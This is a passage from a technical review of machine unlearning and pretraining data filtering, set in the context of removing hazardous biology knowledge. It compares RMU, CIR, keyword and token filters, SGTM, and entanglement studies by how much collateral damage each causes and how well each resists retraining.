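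This explains part of RMU's record, but not the damage to virology, which was severe even though the suppression was shallow. Blocking access to a field also blocks access to whatever produces similar activations. The lost virology knowledge may well be recoverable too, but users of the unlearned model would still lack it.

Doing more damage to a model does not guarantee deeper removal of hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger used RMU to make a model forget a set of dates, and increased its strength until accuracy on retained questions had fallen to 25%. Retraining still recovered most of the dates.

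CIR is the main evidence that removal can be deep and still do little damage, but that evidence comes from a small, carefully prepared forget set. The final tests covered 112 biology questions and 165 cybersecurity questions. For each question, Sondej and Yang generated three short sentences stating the fact it asks about. RMU was trained on papers instead of material based on the WMDP questions, so its effect had to generalize to them. Sondej and Yang also measured damage as prediction error on Wikipedia text, another broad average, and give no scores for virology or computer security.

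There may be a deeper conflict between removing a whole field and sparing related harmless knowledge. RMU acts on what hazardous texts have in common, which lets it suppress a field from a small sample but also causes it to damage related harmless knowledge. CIR deliberately leaves those common features alone, so it can remove listed facts precisely but probably won't remove facts missing from the list. To remove a domain with CIR, a developer would have to list the facts in it, and Sondej and Yang expect full protection to require orders of magnitude more facts than they used.

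At the reported rate of about two seconds per biology fact, removing 100,000 facts would take less than three days on one graphics processor, so the obstacle might be damage to the model rather than computing time. The biology run stopped after 16 passes, evidently because it had reached the 0.1% limit on damage. If damage grew in proportion to the number of facts, removing ten times as many would cause about 1% damage, a level at which further forgetting no longer lasted. Damage might grow more slowly if facts from one field can share updates, or faster if they interfere. Nobody has yet tested this by running CIR on forget sets of increasing size.

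## Keeping a domain out during training

RMU's damage to virology could come from the missing knowledge or from the removal procedure. Keeping a domain out of the training data helps separate the two, because no procedure alters the trained model, so whatever the model lacks is due to the missing text.

Real filters also discard harmless text, so a filtered model's losses include the effect of those mistakes. The mistakes had little effect on Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, but ordinary language is harder to sort because articles about medicine, economics and even sport mention viruses.

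### Training without the hazardous papers

*Deep Ignorance* reports the largest of these experiments on hazardous biology. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with many more scientific papers.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, such as "phlebovirus", which a language model extracted from papers on hazardous topics. Documents with two or more of these terms go to a small classifier, which estimates how likely they are to contain hazardous knowledge. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document the keyword search flags. The weak filter does the same for the web text but uses the classifier in the final phase. Even with the classifier running throughout, filtering took less than 1% of the computation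 needed for training.

The researchers tested for hazardous knowledge with two versions of the WMDP biology questions. The multiple-choice version leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the second version, the model scores each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

| | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
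|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Final-phase documents removed | 0% | 4.96% | 9.36% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Both filters roughly halved the model's margin over guessing on the first biology test and brought its score on the second close to guessing. The stronger filter discarded nearly twice as many documents in the final phase, with no consistent effect on forgetting. The model trained with it scored 1.6 points lower on MMLU than the one trained with the weak filter, but that difference is too small to show that the stronger filter did more damage. The paper gives two scores for the unfiltered model on one of the general tests, 47.1% and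 51.9%, so gaps of a few points may be noise. For the same reason, the higher average with the weak filter doesn't show that filtering helped.

These results also don't show how filtering affects knowledge of harmless virology. The researchers tested school and college biology separately from other subjects, but left virology out of both groups because it overlaps with the hazardous questions. We therefore can't compare a filtered model with Zephyr on virology, where RMU did the most damage.

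The filtered models were much harder to retrain than models treated after training. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous papers, which the researchers estimated was more than ten times what the best post-training methods withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles internal representations much as RMU does. It had no such effect on the filtered models, as we would expect if they had never learned the facts.

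The 305 million tokens are 0.06% of the original training data. The researchers argue that collecting suitable text would be harder for an attacker than paying for the computation, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer.

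### Why filters remove too much

Two figures describe a filter's errors. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that really are hazardous. Together they determine the removed fraction:

removed fraction = hazardous fraction × recall / precision.

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on a labelled test set of 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 (36%) were hazardous. Filtering with it would therefore have removed about 24,100 documents, or 80% of the set. About 13,500 of those were harmless, more than two thirds of all the harmless documents in the set.

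We can't apply the 44% to the training data. Many of the harmless test documents were biology papers or web pages that the keyword list had already flagged, so they were unusually hard to sort. But hazardous documents are much rarer on the web than in the test set, which lowers precision. Suppose 1% of a corpus is hazardous, and a filter with 98% recall wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless documents. The filter would remove 5.9% of the corpus, and five sixths of that would be harmless.

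A third filter gives a rough idea of how many documents were actually hazardous. It used the classifier in both phases and discarded only documents the classifier rated more likely hazardous than not. This removed 0.94% of the web documents, compared with 8.42% for keywords alone. If the classifier was about right, roughly eight of every nine web documents the keyword filter discarded were harmless.

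Random samples of the documents discarded in the final phase include obvious mistakes, even though the classifier used a very cautious setting. Among them are a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. Losing such texts probably does little damage, because the training data contains many others like them. But most of the documents discarded in that phase were scientific papers, often on biomedicine, public health or virology. Discarding a harmless virology paper by mistake is more serious, because it has fewer substitutes.

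### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filters that drop whole documents also remove too much, because a document can mix wanted and unwanted text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models trained on educational web pages while keeping biology. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. About 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token, so a document filter also misses a lot of medical text unless it discards most of the corpus.

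They therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens, then used the labels to either mask or remove the medical ones. With masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal skips that training too, and also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. With token removal, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, did no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size, because additional training taught the filtered models less medicine than it taught the unfiltered ones.

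The figure of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation. Computation grows roughly with the square of model size when training data grows in proportion, so the smallest unfiltered model, with 61 million parameters, would have used about 1/900 as much computation as the largest. Reaching 1/7,000 means extending the curve to models smaller than any in the comparison. Exam results do confirm that the effect is large, as the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

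Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. The loss again fell on knowledge close to the filtered domain, even though nothing had altered the model after training. Some of the loss occurred because Rathi and Radford counted human physiology, immunology and virology as medicine, and so filtered them out.

### From 3% to 50% of the training text

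Rathi and Radford also directly tested the effect of removing more data. They adjusted the classifiers' thresholds to discard between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained models with 521 million parameters on the rest. At equal levels of forgetting, token filtering did less damage to the models' performance on biology than document filtering.

In a related test with models of several sizes, more aggressive token filtering made the models worse at everything, including non-medical text, but it improved the trade-off between forgetting and retention in models that were large enough. An aggressive filter removes almost all of the medical text but only part of the rest. For example, if medicine makes up 10% of a corpus, a filter that discards half of all tokens might remove 99.9% of the medical tokens and 44% of the others. A large model can learn most general skills from the non-medical text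 that remains.

Removing a larger fraction did more total damage, but for large models it could do less damage for a given amount of forgetting. This works only if the filter ranks text well. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. The slowdown on medicine was also about ten times smaller when they began filtering only after 40% of training.

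Careless filtering can leave a model nearly as easy to retrain as unlearning does. To regain the medical performance of the unfiltered model, the largest model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU, but the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. The document filter in *Deep Ignorance* did much better compared with post-training methods, perhaps because its keyword list gave up precision for very high recall.

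### Reserving part of the network for biology

Instead of discarding the unwanted text, a developer can train on it and confine what the model learns to a part that is easy to delete. Cloud and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 as gradient routing. Shilov and colleagues refined it into selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method that reserved a few heads and hidden units of their Wikipedia models for biology and set them to zero at the end. During training, the program handles three groups of articles differently:

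1. When an article is labelled as biology, the whole network processes the text. The program calculates the gradient for every weight, then sets it to zero for all weights outside the reserved part, so only the reserved part learns from the article.
2. For a random tenth of the other articles, the program switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. On all remaining articles, the whole network trains normally.

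The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients at the activations instead of at the weights. This also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, which disrupts their training. On Wikipedia, the model was only about as good as one trained for a fifth as long with the weak filter.

SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missed labels. Once the reserved part of the network starts to specialize in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes that part too, even though the training method doesn't force it to. Shilov and colleagues measured this in their bilingual models by leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of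 the network, whereas a filter with the same errors would have let all 144 million tokens through.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, so we don't know whether the trend continues.

### Biology alone, or medicine too

The weak and strict filters that Shilov and colleagues used for comparison also show the effect of removing adjacent subjects along with biology. The researchers expressed each loss as a compute penalty, the share of its training computation that an unfiltered model could do without and still predict the text as well as the filtered model. A negative penalty means the filtered model did better.

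| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Widening the filter increased the penalty on biology by one point and the penalty on adjacent subjects by 60 points. It increased the amount of text needed to relearn biology by only 8%. For a developer who wants to remove only biology, the wider filter does a lot of extra damage for little benefit. The additional loss occurs because the model was never trained on the articles that the wider filter removed, not because the method is faulty.

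The weak filter gives the best estimate of the effect of missing knowledge alone. Filtering biology out of the training data made the model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, with a penalty of 7%. That figure is probably too low, because the filtered model's extra training on other subjects should have offset some of the loss.

SGTM did more damage than the weak filter, with a penalty of 38% on adjacent subjects and about 5% on general topics (Shilov and colleagues also give the general figure as 6%). Some of the difference comes from the restrictions on training, and some probably comes from more thorough removal, because biology in medical articles can end up in the reserved part of the network and be removed with it. The weak filter leaves those articles in the training data.

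Relearning biology took 92 million tokens after SGTM, the same as after the strict filter and seven times as many as after RMU. That is about two thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the whole corpus. But the SGTM model was also weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared it with filtered models that they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. In that comparison, the SGTM model took about as long to relearn biology as the model with the weak filter.

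Much of SGTM's success also comes from the model never learning biology well. Even before deletion, its compute penalty on biology was 85%, presumably because a small reserved part learns slowly when most of the network is frozen. A looser version with four times as many reserved hidden units learned more biology, with a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. It forgot slightly less than either filter achieved, but it gives the developer two usable models from one training run.

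*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tested GRAM, a method for making several domains removable at once, on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM improved on the best trade-offs from filtering, unlearning after training, and fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each domain.

### A removable part for every article

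Reserving separate neurons for each domain is practical for four domains but not for millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) let documents share neurons in different combinations. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each feed-forward layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title seeds a random number generator, which picks the 100 neurons from the pool that are active when the model reads that article.

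Training separates the facts without anyone specifying where each one belongs. When a fact appears in only one article, both the shared neurons and the article's own 100 neurons start to learn it. Updates from every other article interfere much more with the shared neurons, so the article's own neurons learn the fact first. Once they predict it well, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn from. Facts that appear in many articles are repeatedly reinforced in the shared neurons and end up stored there.

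To make the model forget an article, Ghosal and colleagues replaced the article's 100 neurons with those of the most similar other article. The model lost facts that had appeared only in the target article but kept facts that other articles also contained or that could be inferred from them. On all three kinds of fact, it closely matched a retrained model. Gradient ascent and NPO, by contrast, damaged related facts about as quickly as they removed the target.

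Removal also worked in a second model, where Ghosal and colleagues treated all seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source switched off, the model relearned the books at the same rate as a model that had never been trained on them, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning reversed unlearning with NPO. The design had no measurable effect on general ability. The model averaged 56.0% across four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

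These tests removed one source at a time, and the effect of removing more would depend on how the developer switches a source off. If the developer only stops using each article's combination of neurons, removing any number of articles does not damage the others. But the weights still contain the facts, and anyone who has the weights and knows how titles map to neurons could switch an article back on. For a model with published weights, the developer would have to set the neurons to zero permanently, an option that Ghosal and colleagues describe but did not test.

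Permanently deleting articles would quickly damage the remaining ones, because each neuron in the pool is used by about 75,000 articles. Deleting one article switches off 1.25% of the pool. If each article's combination of neurons is random, deleting 10 articles switches off 12%, deleting 55 switches off half, and deleting 100 switches off 72%. Every remaining article loses the same share of its own neurons on average. The shared neurons would stay on, so the model would keep its general abilities while losing more and more facts specific to single articles. With a larger pool, it would still lose these facts, but more slowly.

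Removing virology article by article would also miss much of the field, because facts that many virology articles repeat end up in the shared neurons. The developer could instead define virology as a single source before training, as in the Harry Potter test, and delete it by removing one set of neurons. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a request that doesn't match a source defined in advance.

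## Does entanglement explain the damage?

Sondej and Yang calculated the weight update that would make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France. It had a cosine similarity of 84% with the update for forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain, where 100% would mean that both updates point in the same direction. If the updates are equally long, a small step along the first one raises the loss on the Spanish fact by about 84% as much as it raises the loss on the French fact.

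The overlap depends on the form of a sentence as well as its content. When the fact about France was stated in Russian, its similarity to the English sentence was only 16%. Unlearning the English sentence would therefore damage the model's knowledge of Spain's capital about five times as much as its knowledge of the fact about France when stated in Russian. For an English sentence on a less related subject, such as diamond containing carbon, the similarity was about 8%.

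The usual explanation of collateral damage is entanglement. If two pieces of knowledge share representations or parameters, removing one also changes the other. Entanglement could explain why one removal does more damage than another of the same size without explaining why damage grows as removals get larger.

### Putting a number on overlap

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured entanglement in image classifiers. They took the vector φ that each training image produces just before the final classification layer and compared the forget and retain sets:

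score = (average of ‖φ − μ_F‖² over the forget set + average of ‖φ − μ_R‖² over the retain set) / (½ · (‖μ_F − μ‖² + ‖μ_R − μ‖²)).

μ_F and μ_R are the mean vectors of the two sets, and μ is the mean of all the data. The score is high when both sets are widely spread and their means are close together. For example, suppose two sets of equal size lie on a line, each with an average squared distance of 1 from its own mean. The score is 2 if their means are 2 apart and 200 if they are 0.2 apart.

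Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images with entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. All the unlearning methods they tested were further from the retrained model on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one. Methods that train the network on wrong labels, including SalUn, did especially badly, probably because a wrong label for one image also changes the predictions for similar images. But the researchers chose the images by their distance from the mean of all the data, so the sets may also differ in how typical their images are.

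The score also changes with the size of the forget set. A larger forget set moves μ closer to the forget set's mean, which shrinks the denominator. If the forget and retain means stay the same distance apart, the score rises by about 20% when the forget set grows from 1% to 10% of the data, and roughly doubles by 50%. This doesn't affect Zhao and colleagues' comparison, because their forget sets were equally large, but a study of growing forget sets would have to correct for it.

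Facts can be poorly localized without being entangled. Suppose a layer has two neurons. One fact raises the activation of both, and another raises the first and lowers the second. Neither fact is localized to one neuron, and switching off either neuron damages both facts. But their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so a developer could erase one direction without affecting the other.

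Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so even unrelated knowledge overlaps slightly. Superposition is one cause of entanglement, but related facts can also overlap because they use the same feature, such as the concept of a capital city. This could happen even in a network with enough dimensions for every feature.

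Entanglement is a property of a trained model, and two models can separate the same subjects to different degrees. A study that compares only how similar texts are in topic therefore measures a likely cause of entanglement rather than entanglement itself.

### Damage fades with distance

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far damage spreads through a language model. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set separately. They kept the training settings the same across all runs of a given method. The table shows the average results for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B.

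| Passages tested | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Accuracy lost on questions about them |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times | 9.3 points |
| Same subject | 3.49 times | 3.6 points |
| Other subjects | 2.31 times | 2.9 points |

Damage fell with distance from the forget set in all six combinations of two models and three unlearning methods. The runs were equally long, so training length can't explain why nearby passages were damaged more. But the damage also reached other subjects, where log perplexity rose about half as much as on the forget set. Overlap between particular topics can't explain this wider damage, though shared representations of ordinary English might.

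Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning. On Llama, the distance between the average forget passage and the average test passage predicted the ranking of damage with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.60, depending on the method, which leaves much of the ranking unexplained. Adding features such as text length brought the correlation to between 0.54 and 0.59 for all three methods. The distances came from a separate text encoder, so they measure similarity of topic.

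Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found the same pattern using distances between a language model's representations. They then trained more often on the retained examples closest to the forget set. This raised the retention score on Llama 3 8B by about 6 points with each of two training algorithms and hardly changed forgetting. The retention tests cover knowledge close to the forget set, so extra training on such knowledge should help whatever the cause of the damage. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement*, first raise the forget loss while protecting less related examples, then limit the damage to closely related ones.

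### Overlap multiplied by training length

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* derives this pattern for linear regression. The developer deletes one example, x_f, by taking T steps of gradient ascent with learning rate η. For a retained example x_q, the expected squared error exceeds that of the retrained model by

⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · c · σ²,

plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. The first factor is the squared overlap between the two examples, and σ² is the noise in the data. The factor c is the same for every retained example. If x_f has length 1, the proof gives c = ((1 + 2η)^T − 1)².

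Doubling the overlap therefore quadruples the damage. Doubling the number of training steps can increase it even more. With η = 0.05, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the damage by about 13. The extra steps scale up the damage to all retained examples, and those with the most overlap are still damaged most.

When the forget set contains several examples, the result for logistic regression with random labels depends on how much of a retained example lies in the span of the forget examples. Further training on the whole retain set can repair the model's outputs on that set, but it doesn't generally repair them for new examples that lie partly in the same span.

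The image experiments compared each method with a retrained network, so they measured collateral damage directly. The researchers deleted half of the "couch" pictures from CIFAR-100. Compared with retraining, a method called influence unlearning lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on all test images, but by 17.6 points on test images of couches and 25 points on the couch pictures that the network was supposed to keep.

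The damage was much smaller when the researchers replaced the random labels with predictions from a small network trained on retained pictures close to the forget set. The shortfall on retained couches was 2.2 points, compared with 11.4 for random labels, and the overall results were also closer to those of retraining. Both methods started from equally entangled networks, so the damage from entanglement also depends on the method.

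### Facts taught in the same passage

Rewriting the training text can change how strongly facts are tied together. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* did this with 862 facts about 100 invented people. Some models learned each fact from separate sentences, and others learned from short biographies that combined several facts. The study then used gradient ascent to remove about 100 facts.

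The scores below are areas under the trade-off curve, adjusted for how well each model knew the facts at the start. A score of 0.5 means that the model lost the facts it was meant to forget and the facts it was meant to keep at the same rate. Higher scores mean more selective forgetting.

| Training text | Facts to forget | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sentences | 100 scattered facts | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
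| Woven biographies | 100 scattered facts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Woven biographies | All 102 facts about 12 people | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Biographies listing facts in separate sentences | 100 scattered facts | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

With woven biographies, the models lost the facts they were meant to keep at least as fast as the facts they were meant to forget. Writing the same facts as separate sentences within each biography restored most of the selectivity. Forgetting everything about a few people also restored much of it, but less. The two middle rows use the same training text and nearly the same number of facts, so the difference between them comes from which facts the researchers grouped together.

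This is stronger evidence than the distance studies, because the researchers changed the suspected cause. However, they didn't measure entanglement inside the models. Separate sentences may also have made the facts easier to unlearn for another reason, such as matching the form of the unlearning text.

### Horses and donkeys

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measured how much concepts overlap inside an image generator before removing anything. Prompts that produce horses yield a cloud of activations at a chosen layer. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of that cloud's volume that overlaps with other concepts' activations. Measuring volume is impractical in so many dimensions, so they counted how many horse activations lay close to an activation for a neighbouring concept, such as a donkey or a foal.

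They also proved a lower limit on damage:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

Here ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept, and γ is the average distance that activations for other concepts move. L limits how quickly a picture's content can change as activations move. For equally thorough erasure, doubling κ doubles the minimum damage.

The limit depends on strong assumptions. The proof assumes that erasing horses moves every activation in the horse region by at least some minimum distance, even if a donkey prompt produced it. This excludes methods that use information from elsewhere in the network to tell the two animals apart. The proof also needs a regularity assumption to connect κ, which is a share of the horse region, to γ, which is an average over prompts for all other concepts. Even if a few closely related concepts cover most of the horse region, most other prompts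 may lie nowhere near it.

The researchers tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On average over five concepts, no method both removed the target from more than 90% of direct requests and preserved more than 80% of the model's ability to draw the target's neighbours. The table shows the results for STEREO, one of the most thorough methods.

| Concept erased | Estimated κ | Average movement of neighbours' activations | Ability to draw neighbours, relative to the original |
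|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 75.9 | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 234.2 | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 233.4 | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 240.9 | 13.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 257.0 | 1.8% |

The movement of activations is almost proportional to κ, as the theorem suggests for a method close to the limit. The ability to draw neighbours follows κ less closely. Between castle and cat, the movement triples but this ability falls by only 4 points, while between cat and dog, the movement grows by a tenth and the ability falls by 26 points. Four of the five concepts are animals with similar values of κ, so the evidence for proportionality depends heavily on the fifth, castle.

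Wang and colleagues therefore tested four methods on five more concepts, including snakes and cars. Averaged over the methods, the ability to draw neighbours fell steadily as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The correlation was negative for every method, as predicted, but none of the correlations was statistically significant.

Castles also show why topic and entanglement are different. Their estimated κ was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, a later generator. Some of that difference may not come from the models, because the Stable Diffusion 1.4 estimate rose to 0.77 when the researchers measured it earlier in image generation. The ranking of concepts was more stable than their κ values.

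### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

Concepts differ in many ways besides their overlap, so a cleaner test would remove the same knowledge with the same method from models that differ only in entanglement. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, using six language models of 254 million parameters.

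All six models learned from the same English Wikipedia text. To vary entanglement, the researchers used SGTM, which steers what a model learns from biology articles into a small reserved part of the network. They applied it during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they then left the reserved part in place and removed biology with ordinary unlearning methods, which used no information about how the models had been trained.

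They first checked whether the training had worked. For each model, they averaged the final-layer activations over each of 1,024 test passages and compared the subjects using three measures of separation, including a score like the one Zhao and colleagues used. On all three, biology moved further from other subjects as the share of SGTM training grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the models fell into a more entangled group and a less entangled one. As a control, the researchers compared general topics with medicine, chemistry and earth science, which SGTM was not set up to separate. The distance between these also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much.

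They then applied three unlearning methods:

- **WGA** combines gradient ascent on biology with training on retained text, and puts more weight on tokens that the model predicts confidently.
- **RMU** scrambles the internal representations of biology text.
- **WDR** trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their starting values. It uses no biology text at all.

The researchers tried four to six settings per method, ran each setting five times, and built a trade-off curve for every model. They stopped a run once its prediction error on biology slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology, because further increases would reflect general breakdown. The table compares the curves at the point where error on biology had risen by 0.4 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

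| Method | Damage to general topics in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones | The same for medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear difference |
| WDR | about 1.3 times, with overlapping error ranges | slightly more, with overlapping error ranges |

With WGA, the trade-off curves formed the same two groups as the entanglement measurements. A model with 40% SGTM training did about as badly as one with none, and a model with 60% did about as well as one with 100%. This suggests that the damage depended more on entanglement than on the amount of SGTM training. The RMU results fit this pattern less well, because the model with 20% SGTM training was still highly entangled but did about as well as the less entangled group. RMU also did only about a hundredth as much damage to general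 topics as WDR, so the fourfold difference is between very small losses.

This is the strongest evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed other properties of the models. The most obvious is localization, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the benefit came from keeping biology in a small part of the network or from separating its representations from others.

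The models probably also differed in how well they had learned biology. When Shilov and colleagues used SGTM throughout training, their model learned the subject poorly even before they deleted the reserved part. Weakly learned knowledge may be easier to remove. The same rise in error also means a larger share of knowledge was lost if the model had learned less.

There was only one model for each level of SGTM training, and the five runs varied only the unlearning. In the artificial task by Michaud and colleagues, models with the same design and data could differ in whether a removed skill came back. With only six models in two groups, chance could therefore have played some part, although a fourfold difference with two unrelated methods is hard to dismiss.

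### Other explanations

Limiting the growth of edited weights prevented many collapses in long series of edits, but not the damage to related facts. Weight drift therefore seems to explain general collapse better than it explains damage to related facts. Consistent with this, WDR, which forgets by moving the weights without targeting biology, benefited least from lower entanglement. However, no study here varied drift and entanglement separately.

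When every run has the same number of updates, training length can't explain why damage falls with distance. But it may well explain why larger forget sets do more damage, since researchers usually train longer on them.

**Frequency.** *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested whether facts a model has seen more often are harder to remove. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies, showing the models one group's biographies ten times as often as the others. They then made the models unlearn answers to questions about these people's employers.

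In the smallest model, gradient ascent brought accuracy on those questions below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography instead, it scored about 20 points higher on the frequent group than on the rare one. The attributes were random, so people in the frequent group had no closer ties to others than people in the rare group did. Frequency therefore made removal harder without any obvious difference in entanglement.

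Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data, using real facts such as capitals and book authors. For the same loss of general performance, the model forgot frequent facts less than rare ones. Frequency and entanglement are harder to separate here, because a famous capital appears in many contexts and probably has more connections to other knowledge.

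How often facts appear in the training data could also contribute to the effect of size. If a developer expands a forget set from a few obscure findings to all of virology, the set will include many basic facts that appear thousands of times in that data. The average fact in the set is then harder to remove, even if the number of facts does no harm in itself. Studies can avoid this problem by enlarging the forget set at random, but it remains when a policy moves from a narrow topic to a broad one.

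Zhao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in image classifiers, where the images hardest to unlearn were the unusual ones that a network recognizes only if it has trained on them. The two results are compatible because the studies had different goals. A network retrained without an ordinary image would still recognize it, so unlearning that image requires little change, whereas Krishnan and colleagues wanted the model to lose a fact completely, however often it had appeared.

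If damage came only from poor localization, meaning changes to the wrong weights, then choosing the weights better should prevent it. To test this on the French fact, Sondej and Yang used the capital of Italy to identify weights that related facts also depend on, and blocked updates to them. The remaining update still affected the capital of Spain 33% as strongly as it affected a paraphrase of the French fact. Blocking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced this to 5%. This worked better because each row or column corresponds to one element of a layer's output or input, so blocking it removes a shared element of the representation from the update instead of isolated weights.

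Removing shared directions worked better still, because a single element can be part of several representations. Localizing to individual weights was therefore too fine to prevent the damage, and localizing to single elements was still too coarse. This supports entanglement as the more useful description, at least for single facts. Localization could still help when a model has learned to keep a whole subject in one place, as with SGTM.

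### How much damage, and why it grows

The experiments that tie damage most closely to entanglement kept the size of the removal nearly constant. Zhao and colleagues always removed 3,000 images, Su and colleagues 50 passages, and Wybitul and colleagues one subject. These results help explain how much damage a given removal does, but they don't show that entanglement makes damage grow as more is removed.

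Random deletion suggests that something besides entanglement contributes to the damage. A random 5% of a dataset resembles the rest as closely as a random half does, so entanglement is about equally high at both sizes. Yet SalUn fell much further behind the retrained model at the larger size. Rising entanglement can't explain that wider gap, though constant entanglement could still contribute if every extra example or training step adds to the damage.

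Superposition shows how this could happen with knowledge edits. Two random directions in a layer with 14,336 dimensions, the number in Llama-3-8B's edited layers, have an average squared cosine of 1/14,336, so one edit barely disturbs an unrelated fact. If edits are equally large and push the fact's output in unrelated directions, the disturbance grows with the square root of the number of edits, even though the overlap between any two facts stays the same. After 1,000 edits, it is about a quarter of what one direct edit to the fact would cause, and after 14,336 it is equal.

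This fits the slow leakage that Liu, Liu and Li found with AlphaEdit. It doesn't explain the sudden collapses of some edited models or the early damage to related facts, whose directions overlap far more than random ones do.

Entanglement can also make a larger removal less damaging per fact. If facts lay on a grid, each related to the four next to it, removing 100 scattered facts would expose up to 400 neighbours to damage, but removing a block of 10 by 10 would expose only 40. A block of 20 by 20 contains four times as many facts but would expose only twice as many neighbours. Real facts are related in many more ways than a grid allows, so the number of neighbours per removed fact probably falls more slowly as the block grows. The effect was modest in the biographies, where forgetting whole people was more selective than forgetting the same number of scattered facts.

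To find out whether entanglement causes the damage to grow with the size of the deletion, researchers would have to vary size and entanglement separately. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* deleted 50% and 90% of a class, but the larger deletion also leaves fewer close neighbours, so both change together. In a better experiment, researchers could take models like those of Wybitul and colleagues and remove an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of biology from each, choosing the smaller portions at random from the whole subject so that their content stays comparable. They would compare full trade-off curves, tune the protection of retained knowledge at every size, and train reference models without each portion.

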